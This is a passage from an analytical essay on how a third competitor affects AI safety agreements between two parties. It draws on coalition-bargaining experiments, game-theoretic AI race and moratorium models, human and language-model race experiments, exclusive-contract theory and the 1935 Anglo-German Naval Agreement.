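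Shinoda and Funaki's experiment was closer to the running example. At Waseda University in Tokyo, students in groups of three had five minutes to reach an agreement, and any of them could make a public offer at any time. In one game, all three could earn 120 together, A and B could earn 100, A and C 90, and B and C 50. The core again contains only one division, which gives 70 to A, 30 to B and 20 to C. Of the 120 groups that played this game, only 31 made a three-way deal, and only one of those chose the core division. A and B made a deal without C in 52 groups, and A and C made one without B in 34.

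Shinoda and Funaki conclude that the existence of a core strongly encourages three-way deals. Across their ten games, 285 of 600 groups made such a deal in games with a core, compared with 82 of 600 in games without one. This comparison overstates the effect, because in four of the five games without a core, A and B could earn the full 120 by themselves, so they gained nothing by including C. Shinoda and Funaki acknowledge this problem and suggest further games to address it.

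Raising only the value of B and C's deal, from 50 to 70, empties the core, yet the number of three-way deals fell only from 31 to 26. Lowering the three pair values to 70, 50 and 30 raised the number to 109. People seem to respond to how much better the three-way deal is than the alternatives, and to pay little attention to whether the core is empty. If governments behave similarly, a three-party safety agreement worth only slightly more than the two-party alternatives will be fragile even when a stable division exists.

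The students at risk of exclusion competed to make a deal with A. In 242 of the 265 deals between A and C, C gave A more than half of what A and B could have earned together. B and C seldom made a deal with each other, although they could sometimes have earned more that way than by giving so much to A.

### How equal the splits are

When all three agree, they often divide the money more equally than theory predicts. In Shinoda and Funaki's experiment, 148 of the 367 three-way deals were equal splits. Another 115 gave A and B the same amount and C less, although A was always in a stronger position than B. Only 73 followed the predicted ranking, with A getting the most, B less and C the least.

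Even a veto may bring its holder less than expected. In an experiment by Lu and Stancsics, two players in each group of three could earn nothing without the third. All three together could earn 100 points, and the essential player could earn a smaller amount with either of the others. The 144 students, at two universities in Zurich, bargained through unrestricted chat. When the smaller amount was 90, the essential player would have received at least 80 points under the core and about 63 under the Shapley value, but received about 41 on average. When the smaller amount was 10 or 30, the essential player received about a third of the total.

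Equal splits were the most common outcome in every version of the game. The essential player got more than half of the points only by excluding another player. Some of these exclusions came in the last seconds, which may have left the excluded player no time to make a better offer. In another version, one player added nothing to any coalition. Both the core and the Shapley value assign that player 0 points, but the player received 20 on average.

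Murnighan and Roth found results closer to the Shapley value in a 1977 experiment, which Lu and Stancsics summarise. One player was again essential, but adding the third player to a pair created no extra value. They also found that the essential player earned less when the players could communicate more. The different results suggest that a veto is worth more when its holder can leave out one of the other two players without reducing the total value, and when those two players cannot easily discuss what would be fair.

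Equal treatment also occurs in games without an essential player. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), any two of three players could take all 12 available points, so the core was empty and the third player was never needed. All three still joined 57.8 per cent of the agreements. People made every decision, but the screen labelled some players as AI, and these players earned about 18 per cent less than those labelled as human in the same groups. Because the groups had three players from the start, the experiment shows how people treat a dispensable third player but not how an established pair would treat a newcomer. A pair that had already agreed on terms might be less generous, because it would have to give up something it thought it had.

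Complexity may also push people towards equality. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) varied the length of a three-player game with majority rule from one round to three. The first proposer's share fell as the game became longer, to less than half of the prize on average in three-round games, even though players could reduce each longer game to a one-round game by reasoning backwards. In a different kind of coalition game, *Humans and the core partition* (Collins and Etemadidavan, 2022) found that players formed the coalitions that the core predicts in only about 42 per cent of 62 trials.

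Repeated dealings seem to reduce exclusion. Nash, Nagel and colleagues (2012), in *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games*, used the same ten sets of values as Shinoda and Funaki later did, but kept the same three people together in the same roles. Players could transfer their power to one player, who then divided the money. Nearly all groups made three-way deals, and more than half of those deals were equal splits. A greedy player risked punishment in the next round. In Shinoda and Funaki's Tokyo experiment, most groups changed after every round, so A and B could exclude C without consequences. Some groups in that experiment did stay together, which made little difference by itself, but those that could also chat reached three-way deals more often, and some used the chat to plan future rounds.

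States negotiate with the same counterparts for decades, so the repeated games are a better comparison for them than a single round between strangers. A state that expects to need C's help later has a reason to include C now. This reason weakens if A and B believe that the first to build a decisive AI system will no longer need anyone's cooperation.

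## What another competitor does to the value of a safety agreement

If C keeps developing AI outside a deal between A and B, the deal loses some of its value. But C also makes it more dangerous for A and B to have no deal, so they may need an agreement more than before.

### When an outsider raises the gain from agreement

The gain from agreement rises only if the two fallbacks fall by more in total than the value of the deal:

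change in gain = fall in A's fallback + fall in B's fallback − fall in the deal's value

Suppose a safety agreement between two parties is worth 10 in total and each party would get 0 without it, so their joint gain from agreeing is 10. Another competitor then enters and cuts the agreement's value to 7. If each party would now get −2 without a deal, the joint gain rises to 7 − (−2 − 2) = 11. If each would get −1, the gain falls to 7 − (−1 − 1) = 9.

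A larger gain from agreement does not mean that A and B are better off. In both cases they split 7 equally and get 3.5 each, compared with 5 before C appeared. If the talks fail, each loses 5.5 with fallbacks of −2 and 4.5 with fallbacks of −1.

An outsider that threatens one party more than the other also changes the split. If A's fallback falls to −4 and B's stays at 0, the gain is again 11, but A gets 1.5 and B gets 5.5. B does better than it did without C because having no deal would hurt A more.

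Whether C's entry raises the gain from an agreement between A and B depends largely on how A and B would react to C without one. Suppose that every unrestrained programme has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and that a restrained one has none. Without C, an agreement between A and B cuts the total risk from 19 per cent to zero. With C racing outside the agreement, it cuts the risk from 27.1 per cent to 10 per cent. That reduction of 17.1 points is slightly smaller because C might cause a disaster anyway. But suppose competition from C would also push A and B to cut corners, raising each one's chance to 15 per cent. The total risk without an agreement would be about 35 per cent, and an agreement would remove 25 points of it.

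An outsider, C, can raise the gain from an agreement between A and B if it makes their race much more dangerous but adds little danger once they have agreed. It lowers the gain if it can take advantage of their restraint. Models of AI races help show which effect is stronger, but they mostly assume that every competitor acts alone, so any value they suggest for a deal that excludes C is an inference.

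### Speed, safety and the number of firms

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its main parts. Each developer has a level of capability and decides how much speed to give up for safety. The winner's safety level determines the chance of a disaster, which in the 2016 version destroys all the technology's value. A developer that cuts safety is more likely to win, but its rivals then have a reason to cut theirs too.

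In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) add market structure to models of this kind of race. Firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which delays AGI but lowers the risk of the worst outcome, which they call doom.

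If more firms share the same total resources, each has a smaller chance of winning, so it has less reason to make a victory safe and more reason to make it likely. Together the firms spend more on speed, and any AGI they build is more dangerous. This case fits developers that compete for the same chips, staff and investors. A state with its own chip supply would add resources as well as a competitor, so its effect could be different.

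Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size below which firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above it, they expect to lose on average but race anyway. Dziuda explained why in an article by her university's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A firm that drops out will still suffer from any catastrophe its rivals cause, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

A simpler race, which is not the model in their paper, shows how this can happen. Let a firm's chance of winning be its share of all spending on speed. If the winner spent a fifth of its own resources on speed, the chance of a disaster is one in five. A safe victory is worth V to the winner, and a disaster costs every firm L, whoever causes it. If n equal firms each choose their best response to the others, the share of resources that each spends on speed is

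share spent on speed = (n − 1) / [(n − 1) + n × (1 + L/V)]

Each firm's expected payoff is negative once the number of firms, n, exceeds 2 + V/L. If V is 10 and L is 20, the cutoff is 2.5. Two firms each spend a seventh of their resources on speed and expect to gain about 1.4. Three firms each spend two elevenths and expect to lose about 0.9. If one of the three withdrew while the other two kept spending the same share on speed, it would expect to lose about 3.6, so all three keep racing.

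In this same race, delay carries no penalty, so if A and B were alone, they could agree to spend almost everything on safety and would gain 10 between them. If C competes outside the agreement, A and B cannot slow down that much, because C would almost certainly win. Their best joint choice, given C's best response, is for each to spend about 9.5 per cent on speed, while C spends 14.4 per cent.

| Situation | Chance of disaster | A and B together | C |
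|---|---|---|---|
| A and B race, no C | 14% | 2.9 | – |
| A and B agree, no C | Near 0 | 10 | – |
| A, B and C all race | 18% | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| A and B agree, C stays outside | 12% | 0.5 | 1.4 |

C's entry lowers A and B's combined fallbacks by 4.7, but it lowers the value of their deal by 9.5, so the gain from agreement falls from 7.1 to 2.3. The agreement also makes C better off by 2.3, as much as A and B gain together, although C has promised nothing. These numbers depend on the assumptions, but they show how free riding can lower the gain from agreement even when the race has become worse for everyone.

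*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar trap in a race where the winner takes nearly everything. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms deploy AI at an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the possible damage increases. The same is true in the simple race above, where raising L lowers the cutoff of 2 + V/L, so fewer competitors are enough to make the race a losing one. The firms spend more on safety as L rises, but they continue to race.

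Developers may be more willing to accept common limits in a race that everyone expects to lose. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that some firms may support regulation because shared constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. If C's entry takes the race past the critical size, A and B might accept stricter terms than before. They would want those terms to bind C as well, and would gain much less from a deal that excluded C.

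### When a cautious entrant helps

An entrant can also make a race safer. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a government-funded laboratory that puts safety ahead of speed can improve welfare in some environments. If this laboratory reaches AGI first, it is more likely to have built it safely. In this model, the laboratory can also encourage private developers to slow down if it convincingly commits to going slower itself, and slowing down together can leave all of them better off.

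C's effect on the deal therefore depends on both how it develops AI and how capable it is. A public project that began cautiously but sped up after falling behind would become another ordinary competitor. A and B would have to judge this risk before relying on C's caution.

Taking resources away from a competitor can also increase risk. In the model, more resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner, but they raise the risk of doom above a critical market size and lower it below that size. With few competitors, extra resources can let firms spend more on safety as well as speed. A chip limit that slows two developers might therefore leave them with less to spend on safety, while the same limit could reduce the danger in a crowded market.

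### When competitors wait too long

Competition can also make firms release AI too slowly. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that each decide whether to deploy a system now or test it first and perhaps deploy it later. Deploying first wins customers, but it also shows the other firm whether the technology is safe, because the two systems probably share some flaws. Each firm may therefore prefer to let its rival take the risk of deploying first.

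In Choi and colleagues' model, the outcome depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. At lower levels of risk, both firms may deploy too early because neither wants to fall behind. At higher levels, fewer firms deploy than would maximize their joint profit. At still higher levels, neither deploys early, which is also what they would choose if they acted together. The paper calls the middle case "insufficient entry", but "entry" here means an early release by one of the two existing firms. The model does not include a new competitor.

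The result still suggests one way an outsider could help A and B. If C released its system first, A and B could learn from its failures while holding back their own systems, which would make a deal to wait more valuable. This works only if C's failures are small enough to survive. In the model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and the harm then stops, which would not be true of a system that nobody could control. C might also gain a lasting lead from its early release.

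### How far a race goes before it stops

Those models can be used to estimate how dangerous a race is, but not when the competitors would stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms whose technology advances at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves. The more advanced the leading firm's technology, the greater the danger of a disaster that ends all profits. Once both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have already built.

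If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has an upper limit. A firm level with its rival weighs the percentage gain in profit from going slightly further against the added chance of disaster. The limit is the first point where the added risk is at least as large as the gain. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too, so neither has a reason to go on, even without a written agreement.

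A numerical example in *Racing to Ruin* makes it possible to see what a third firm could do. The firms share a prize that grows with their own technology, and whoever is ahead gets a larger share. With n equally advanced firms, the limit would be

limit = (1/κ) × ln{[β + γ × (1 − 1/n)] / λ}

Here β is the growth of the prize, γ is how strongly a lead increases a firm's share, λ is the initial risk and κ is the rate at which risk grows. Fudenberg and Koh give this formula for two firms, so applying it to three is an inference. They note that the argument for the upper limit extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops can expect the remaining ones to stop too.

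With β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, two firms stop after at most 3.5 units of progress and three after at most 3.9, at which point the rate of risk is about a fifth higher. A third firm raises the limit because each of three equal firms has only a third of the market and can take more from the others by pulling ahead. If market shares did not depend on who was ahead, the limit would be 1.0 regardless of the number of firms. C therefore matters most to the original parties when a small lead gains a firm a lot of market share.

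The two-firm model also has a lower limit, about 1.9 with these numbers, at which a firm would stop if its rival had never made any progress. An agreement could in principle stop the race earlier than the competitors would on their own, and a higher upper limit leaves more room to do so. But three firms would have to keep that agreement, and the temptation to pull ahead would be greater.

Fudenberg and Koh discuss two changes to the model that could make an outsider more harmful. In the first, every firm near the front adds to the danger, so a firm that stops makes it safer for the others to continue. They conjecture that stopping first might then embolden a firm's rivals, so A and B could give C a reason to race for longer by holding back. In the second, the danger remains after everyone stops. Firms that already face a high risk then have less future profit to protect and will accept more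 risk to get ahead. If C created such a background risk, A and B might also have less reason to restrain themselves.

These results assume that stopping is permanent and that everyone notices it at once, although *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets firms choose any speed from a pause to a full race.

### What an unknown entrant does to trust

Seeing a rival's decisions is not enough if the rival might never be willing to stop, so *Racing to Ruin* adds a chance that a firm will keep going whatever happens. Each firm estimates how likely the other is to be rational, meaning that it will stop if stopping serves its interests. The firms also learn of each other's stops only after a delay. The outcome depends on which of three zones their trust in each other's rationality falls into.

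- **Low trust:** neither firm ever stops, and a disaster is certain. Each thinks it too likely that the other would carry on.
- **Medium trust:** two outcomes are possible. Rational firms may stop together immediately, or neither may ever stop. Nobody is willing to go first.
- **High trust:** a firm may be willing to stop first. The chance that two rational firms race forever becomes small, although it does not necessarily reach zero.

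The zones can begin at low levels of trust. With one set of Fudenberg and Koh's values and an average delay of two units of time, trust is low when each firm sees less than about a 9 per cent chance that the other is rational, and high from about 17 per cent. If each thinks the chance is 50 per cent, two rational firms race forever at most about 4 per cent of the time. These figures depend on the profits, the risk and the delay, so they do not show how much Washington and Beijing must trust each other.

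The zones apply only to two firms, but they suggest why a newcomer with unknown intentions could be so disruptive. Because the most advanced programme determines the risk, A gains lasting safety only if both B and C stop. If A thinks B has a 50 per cent chance of stopping and C has a 20 per cent chance, and these chances are independent, the chance that both stop is only 10 per cent. With the same cutoffs, A's trust falls from the high zone to the medium one, even though its opinion of B has not changed. If C's chance were 15 per cent, the combined chance would be 7.5 per cent and A's trust would be in the low zone. A third firm would also change the cutoffs, and nobody has calculated the new ones.

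A competitor that is far behind should do less damage to trust. If C is years behind, A and B can still avoid some risk by stopping until it catches up, and they could use that time to find out whether C would accept limits. They would have much less time for this if C were already close to the front.

### Thresholds for a two-country moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would choose to pause developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful mental work. A state can race, with a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins, or pause to make its system as safe as possible. A state that pauses may still build superintelligence first, but it is less likely to if the other state races.

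The value of winning safely is 1. K is what each state loses if someone builds a system that nobody can control. W measures how much better it is to win than to lose safely, q is the other state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and s is the chance that a racing winner avoids disaster. The term b, equal to (1 − s)/σ, measures how much racing helps, with σ standing for uncertainty about the technology. A state will pause if K is at least as large as one of these thresholds:

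- if the other state pauses: K ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^−b) × q − 1
- if the other state races: K ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^b − 1) × q − 1

The two formulas each give one threshold for the leading state and one for the trailing state. The table shows all four thresholds when W is 1, s is 0.85 and σ is 0.2.

| State | Pauses if the other pauses | Pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | K ≥ 0.76 | K ≥ 2.16 |
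| Leader with a 73% chance of winning | Always | K ≥ 0.70 |
| Trailing state with a 27% chance of winning | K ≥ 1.57 | K ≥ 3.63 |

Two equally capable states both race if K is below 0.76 and both pause if it is above 2.16. Between these values, each will pause only if it expects the other to. If one state is ahead and K is 1, the leader pauses whatever the other does, but the trailing state races because racing is its chance to overtake. Lowering W makes it easier for every state to pause, since losing safely is then less bad.

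The model has only two players. Roussel and colleagues, citing Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, expect that more players would make a moratorium rational in fewer cases. Extending the model's formulas to three equal states, A, B and C, supports this. If C races outside the agreement, A will keep a pause with B only when K is at least 2.28, compared with 0.76 without C.

The gain from agreement also falls. If K is 2, a mutual pause is worth 0.75 more to A and B together than a race between them. If C races outside the agreement, a pause by A and B is worth only 0.21 more to them than a race among all three. C lowers A and B's fallbacks by 0.28 in total but lowers the value of their pause by 0.82, because C is the state most likely to win if they pause. The race between firms shows the same pattern. If the original parties' restraint allows an equally capable outsider to take the lead, the deal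 can lose much more value than the fallbacks do.

The two-country moratorium model also seems to conflict with the "suicide region" result. The more harm a disaster would do, the more likely states are to pause in the first model, but the wider the suicide region becomes in the second. The results probably differ because of what a competitor achieves by holding back. In the moratorium model, a state that pauses might still win safely, and pausing lowers the chance that a reckless winner will harm it. In a race where the winner takes almost everything, a firm that holds back may give up the prize and still suffer the disaster.

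The thresholds are more useful as a baseline than as a forecast. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. K also has to reflect how large a loss governments believe they would suffer if they lost control. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived loss is growing, citing opinion polls, open letters and new safety institutes, but none of this evidence shows how large either government thinks the loss would be.

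### Experiments with people

Few experiments have tested whether people behave as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, matched online participants in pairs and told them they were companies developing a technology. In each round, both chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, but could lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

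The study confirmed neither of its preregistered hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60 per cent as when it was 90 per cent. Their willingness to take risks in an earlier test did not predict their choices.

In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the link between being behind and choosing Unsafe was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated link was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations, since a player's earlier choices affect both their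 position and their next move.

If people respond to a rival's unsafe choices by taking more risks, an outsider could make restraint harder even for parties that prefer it. But the experiment always had two players, so it did not test what happens when a third appears. Each setback harmed only one player, whereas a serious AI disaster could harm everyone. Governments also have far more time to decide than the players did, and they must answer to other people for the result.

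### Experiments with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on, tested language models in the same race and extended it to groups of up to five. Two small OpenAI models played 180 races with three, four or five players. The table shows how often they chose Unsafe.

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
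|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Both models chose Unsafe more often with four players than with three, but less often with five than with four. These changes cannot be attributed to the extra competitors alone, because adding players also altered the payoffs and lengthened the prompts, and there was no matching group of two-player races. The results therefore neither support nor contradict the prediction that more competitors make a race less safe.

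Falling behind had no consistent effect either. With no instruction about risk tolerance, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 19.7 per cent of decisions when it was leading and 33.1 per cent when it was last. When the prompt told it to be highly tolerant of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63.2 per cent) than when last (50.2 per cent). Pham and colleagues suggest the reversal may arise because players who often choose Unsafe are more likely to be in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's choices depended mostly on the risk instruction and hardly at all on its position.

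It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Its choices also changed when the experimenters described the same game in different words. The check did not cover the two OpenAI models, which may have understood the race better. But their choices are still poor evidence about how countries would act, because a single sentence in the prompt could affect those choices more than the state of the race did.

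Neither experiment let the players negotiate. A closer test of C's effect would let two players agree to develop safely, then add a third player who is not bound by their agreement.

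## Responses to a rival offer

B expects 5 from its deal with A. If C offers B 6 and B must leave the talks to accept, A has to respond or lose its partner. A can match C's terms, add something that C cannot supply, set a deadline, make B lose something by leaving, invite C into the agreement, or let B deal with both. Most of the theory behind these responses concerns companies and military alliances, so applying it to AI talks is an inference.

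### Finding out whether the offer is real

B may falsely claim to have a rival offer of 6. A does better to concede if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the offer is real.

Suppose A starts out seeing a 10 per cent chance of a real offer. If B would claim to have one whether or not it did, the claim would tell A nothing, and A would hold out at 5. If B only ever told the truth, A would believe it, and B could then gain by lying. The stable outcome lies in between. Game theorists call it a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. As Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) explain in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, each player's moves must be the best available given its beliefs, and its beliefs must follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If m is the chance that B bluffs when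 it has no offer, then

chance that a claim is true = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × m)

A is indifferent between conceding and holding out when this chance is 0.2, which makes m about 44 per cent. If B loses 1 in trust when a bluff is exposed, A concedes half of the time, so B gains nothing on average by bluffing. The harm falls on honest claims, because A still refuses half of the time when the offer is real. B then leaves, although A and B could have made 10 together and B and C can make only 6.

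B can prevent this by showing A the offer. If offers were easy to prove, A could take a lack of proof as a sign that there was no offer. But C has a reason to keep its terms secret, because A cannot match terms it does not know. C might make the offer orally, or withdraw it if B shows it to anyone. Asking C may not help either, since C might falsely confirm an offer to get A to make a concession. B might also hide a real offer if it expected A to punish it for talking to C at all.

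### Matching, adding issues and setting deadlines

Matching the rival offer is the simplest response and leaves A with 4, but it can leave A worse off than losing B if A's other partners want the same terms. Suppose A has six separate deals, including the one with B, and gets 5 from each. If all six partners end up with 6, A is left with 6 × 4 = 24. If A lets B go and keeps the other five on their old terms, it has 5 × 5 = 25.

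A party that always matches its rival's offers also makes it easy for the rival to hurt it. C could bid 9 for B, expecting A to match and keep only 1. But A might stop matching, and C would then have to give B 9 for an agreement worth 6.

A can do better by adding an issue that B values more than A does. In *Negotiation Arithmetic*, James Sebenius (1983) analysed how adding and removing issues changes what negotiators can agree on. If A gives up 0.5 by opening a testing facility to B, and access is worth 1 to B, B's package rises to 6 while A keeps 4.5 instead of 4. The advantage lasts only until C can offer the same thing while giving up no more than A does. Disputes over the added issue can also threaten the rest of the agreement. If A lowers tariffs in exchange for B's commitment to safety rules, a later quarrel over tariffs could end the safety rules too.

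A can set a deadline to get B to sign before C makes a firm offer. Suppose A's terms give B a certain 5 and C has only hinted at 6. If A will withdraw its terms after the deadline, B should wait only if it thinks the chance of a firm offer from C is above five in six. If B expects A to come back with the same terms, it loses little by waiting and may get 6. B has good reason to expect this, since A would lose 5 by walking away. A deadline is more believable when it depends on something A does not control, such as an election or the expiry of an existing treaty.

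### Exclusive contracts

A can also try to bind B before C appears. *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, 1987) shows how this can work between companies. In its model, a buyer wants one unit of a good and values it at 1. The existing seller can make it for ½. A new seller may appear, and its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

Without a contract, the new seller enters when its cost is below ½, which happens half the time. Competition then pushes the price down to ½. If nobody enters, the existing seller charges the full 1 and the buyer gains nothing. The buyer and the existing seller therefore each gain ¼ on average.

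The seller now offers a contract with a price of ¾ and a penalty of ½ if the buyer goes elsewhere. The buyer gains ¼ whatever happens, so it has no reason to refuse. But a new seller must charge ¼ or less to win the buyer, because the buyer also has to pay the penalty. Entry therefore happens only a quarter of the time. The existing seller's expected profit rises to

¾ × (¾ − ½) + ¼ × ½ = 5/16

The extra 1/16 comes from the entrant. A very efficient entrant must cut its price to cover the penalty, which the existing seller collects. The contract also keeps out entrants with costs between ¼ and ½, who could have made the good more cheaply than the existing seller.

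In the running example, suppose B agrees to pay A 2 if B leaves for C. B's share is 5, so C would have to offer more than 7, but it can pay at most 6. B stays, and A no longer has to raise B's share to 6.

B's reason for signing is less obvious. If both expect C to appear, the penalty saves A exactly 1 and costs B exactly 1. B would demand at least 1 in return, so A would gain nothing. Aghion and Bolton's explanation applies only if C might pay more than the total value of A and B's deal. Suppose C could pay 14. Without a penalty, A would bid up to 10 to keep B, so C would win by paying B slightly more than 10, and A would get nothing. With a penalty of 7, C would have to pay B more than 12. B would pay A the 7 and keep 5, so A and B would have 12 between them instead of 10. They could agree in advance how to share the extra 2.

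The same penalty would block C if it could pay only 11, even though B and C would then produce more together than A and B. A and B would then want to lower the penalty and let C in for a price. Kathryn Spier and Michael Whinston (1995) showed that Aghion and Bolton's result disappears if the parties can renegotiate in this way. The result holds again if the seller also makes investments that depend on keeping the buyer.

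Encouraging A to invest in their deal gives B another reason to sign. A might share its testing methods or slow its own programme only if it is confident that B will not take the benefits and leave for C. If that confidence raised the value of the deal from 10 to 12, an equal split would give B 6, as much as C could have offered.

### How a penalty could bind a state

No court is likely to collect a penalty of 2 from a state, so A needs a penalty that it can impose itself or that B has already paid. B could place money or other assets with a neutral party and forfeit them if it left. A could also deliver its side of the bargain, such as chips or access to models, year by year, so that B would lose the remaining deliveries by leaving. A notice period would add some delay. For example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, which gives the other members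 time to make a better offer or prepare for the exit.

Cutting off supplies differs from the penalty in Aghion and Bolton's model because A does not receive what B loses. Threatening a cutoff can deter B from leaving, but it cannot make C pay A for taking B away. A cutoff may also hurt A, whose companies would lose B's business. Once B has left, A gains nothing directly by carrying out the threat. B should believe the threat mainly if A has other partners to deter, or if A would want to cut B off anyway to keep its technology from reaching C.

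### Inviting C in or sharing a partner

A can do better by inviting C in than by competing with it for B, provided that C adds more value than it takes. Suppose C can deal with B but not with A alone, and all three could make an agreement worth 12. If C received 1 and B received the 6 that C could have offered it, A would keep 5. Matching C's offer would have left A with only 4. C would also be better off, because giving B 6 would have left it with nothing. The parties would then have to negotiate the terms on which C enters.

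This response fails if C's main aim is to stop the agreement, since membership would give it a chance to do so from inside. It also fails if C's programme is so hard to inspect that A and B would have to weaken their own rules to include it.

Letting B belong to both agreements works when its obligations to C do not reduce the value of its deal with A. Two agreements that require similar safety tests could coexist and might save B some work. Agreements on sensitive technology are harder to combine, because A may fear that B will pass what it receives to C. Suppose B's ties to C reduce the value of A and B's deal from 10 to 9. Under an equal split, A loses only 0.5, so it would do better to accept the loss than to pay 1 to make B give up those ties. If the ties reduced the value to 7, A would lose 1.5 and should pay.

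### Wedge strategies

C may want to split A and B even if it has little to gain from an agreement of its own. In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011), the political scientist Timothy Crawford calls such efforts wedge strategies, which aim to keep a hostile coalition from forming or to break up an existing one. He argues that the most effective kind is selective accommodation, in which the divider makes concessions to one opponent and withholds them from the others. Threats against the whole group are more likely to push its members together.

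C will offer B more if it is using a wedge strategy. In the running example, C would otherwise offer at most 6, which is what B and C can produce together. If a deal between A and B would also leave C worse off by 3, for example by denying it access to chips, C would offer up to 9 to prevent the deal. A could still match this offer, but it would have only 1 left.

C can also aim for less than getting B to switch sides. Crawford distinguishes winning over an opponent's ally from three smaller aims: making the ally neutral, keeping an uncommitted state from joining the opponent, and weakening an ally's cooperation without ending the alliance. C should be able to achieve these smaller aims with a smaller offer. In AI talks, C might persuade B to stay in the agreement but oppose inspections, which would leave A with a partner in name only and a much weaker deal.

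One of Crawford's cases is Germany's approach to the Soviet Union in the summer of 1939, when Britain and France were negotiating with Moscow for an alliance against Hitler. Germany offered the Soviet Union a free hand in the Baltic region and part of Poland. Britain and France could not match this without sacrificing the countries they were trying to protect, and Moscow signed with Germany in August. A can usually respond to a bigger offer of the same kind, but responding is much harder when C offers something that A cannot give without defeating its own purpose.

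### The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935

In 1935 a German offer on arms limits divided a coalition. In March, Hitler announced that Germany would rebuild a conscript army, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa in April and declared that they would oppose any one-sided repudiation of treaties that endangered peace in Europe. On 21 May, Hitler publicly offered to limit the German navy to 35 per cent of British tonnage.

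Talks opened in London on 4 June. Hitler's envoy, Joachim von Ribbentrop, insisted that Britain accept the ratio before they discussed anything else. The British objected but gave in within days, and the two governments signed on 18 June. The agreement set the 35 per cent ratio for total tonnage and allowed Germany submarines, which Versailles had banned. Germany could build up to 45 per cent of British submarine tonnage, and claimed a right to match it in some circumstances. Germany also promised to keep to the main ratio whatever other countries built, although it could ask for a review if exceptional building elsewhere upset the general balance.

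Britain had strong reasons to accept. It expected Germany to rebuild its fleet with or without permission, and remembered the costly naval race before 1914. Japan threatened British possessions in Asia, so the navy could not concentrate on Europe. The existing naval treaties among the major powers were due to expire at the end of 1936, and a fixed German ratio would make it easier to plan what came next. Joseph Maiolo argues in *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany* (1998) that the Admiralty also hoped to steer Germany towards a conventional fleet, which Britain could fight more easily than one designed to attack merchant ships.

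France and Italy had no part in the agreement. The French government was angry that Britain had excused a breach of a treaty that France had also signed. Mussolini was already preparing to invade Ethiopia, and he now had evidence that Britain would act alone when its own interests were at stake. Italy invaded in October, and the dispute over sanctions that followed did more to destroy the Stresa coalition than the naval agreement did. The agreement weakened the coalition, but the coalition might have collapsed anyway.

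France could not have won Britain back by matching the offer, because only Germany could limit German ships. The Stresa declaration also set no penalty for a member that made its own arrangement. Britain got a 35 per cent limit on Germany's total tonnage, which Germany did not exceed, partly because its shipyards needed years to build that many ships. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, before his fleet had come close to the limit.

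An AI power could make a similar offer. If China promised one government that it would limit its own most advanced systems, no other state could make that promise for it. That government might reasonably accept, even if its partners lost much of their influence over China. It would also need to ask whether the promise ruled out anything China could otherwise have built before it expired.

### The European Union between two AI organisations

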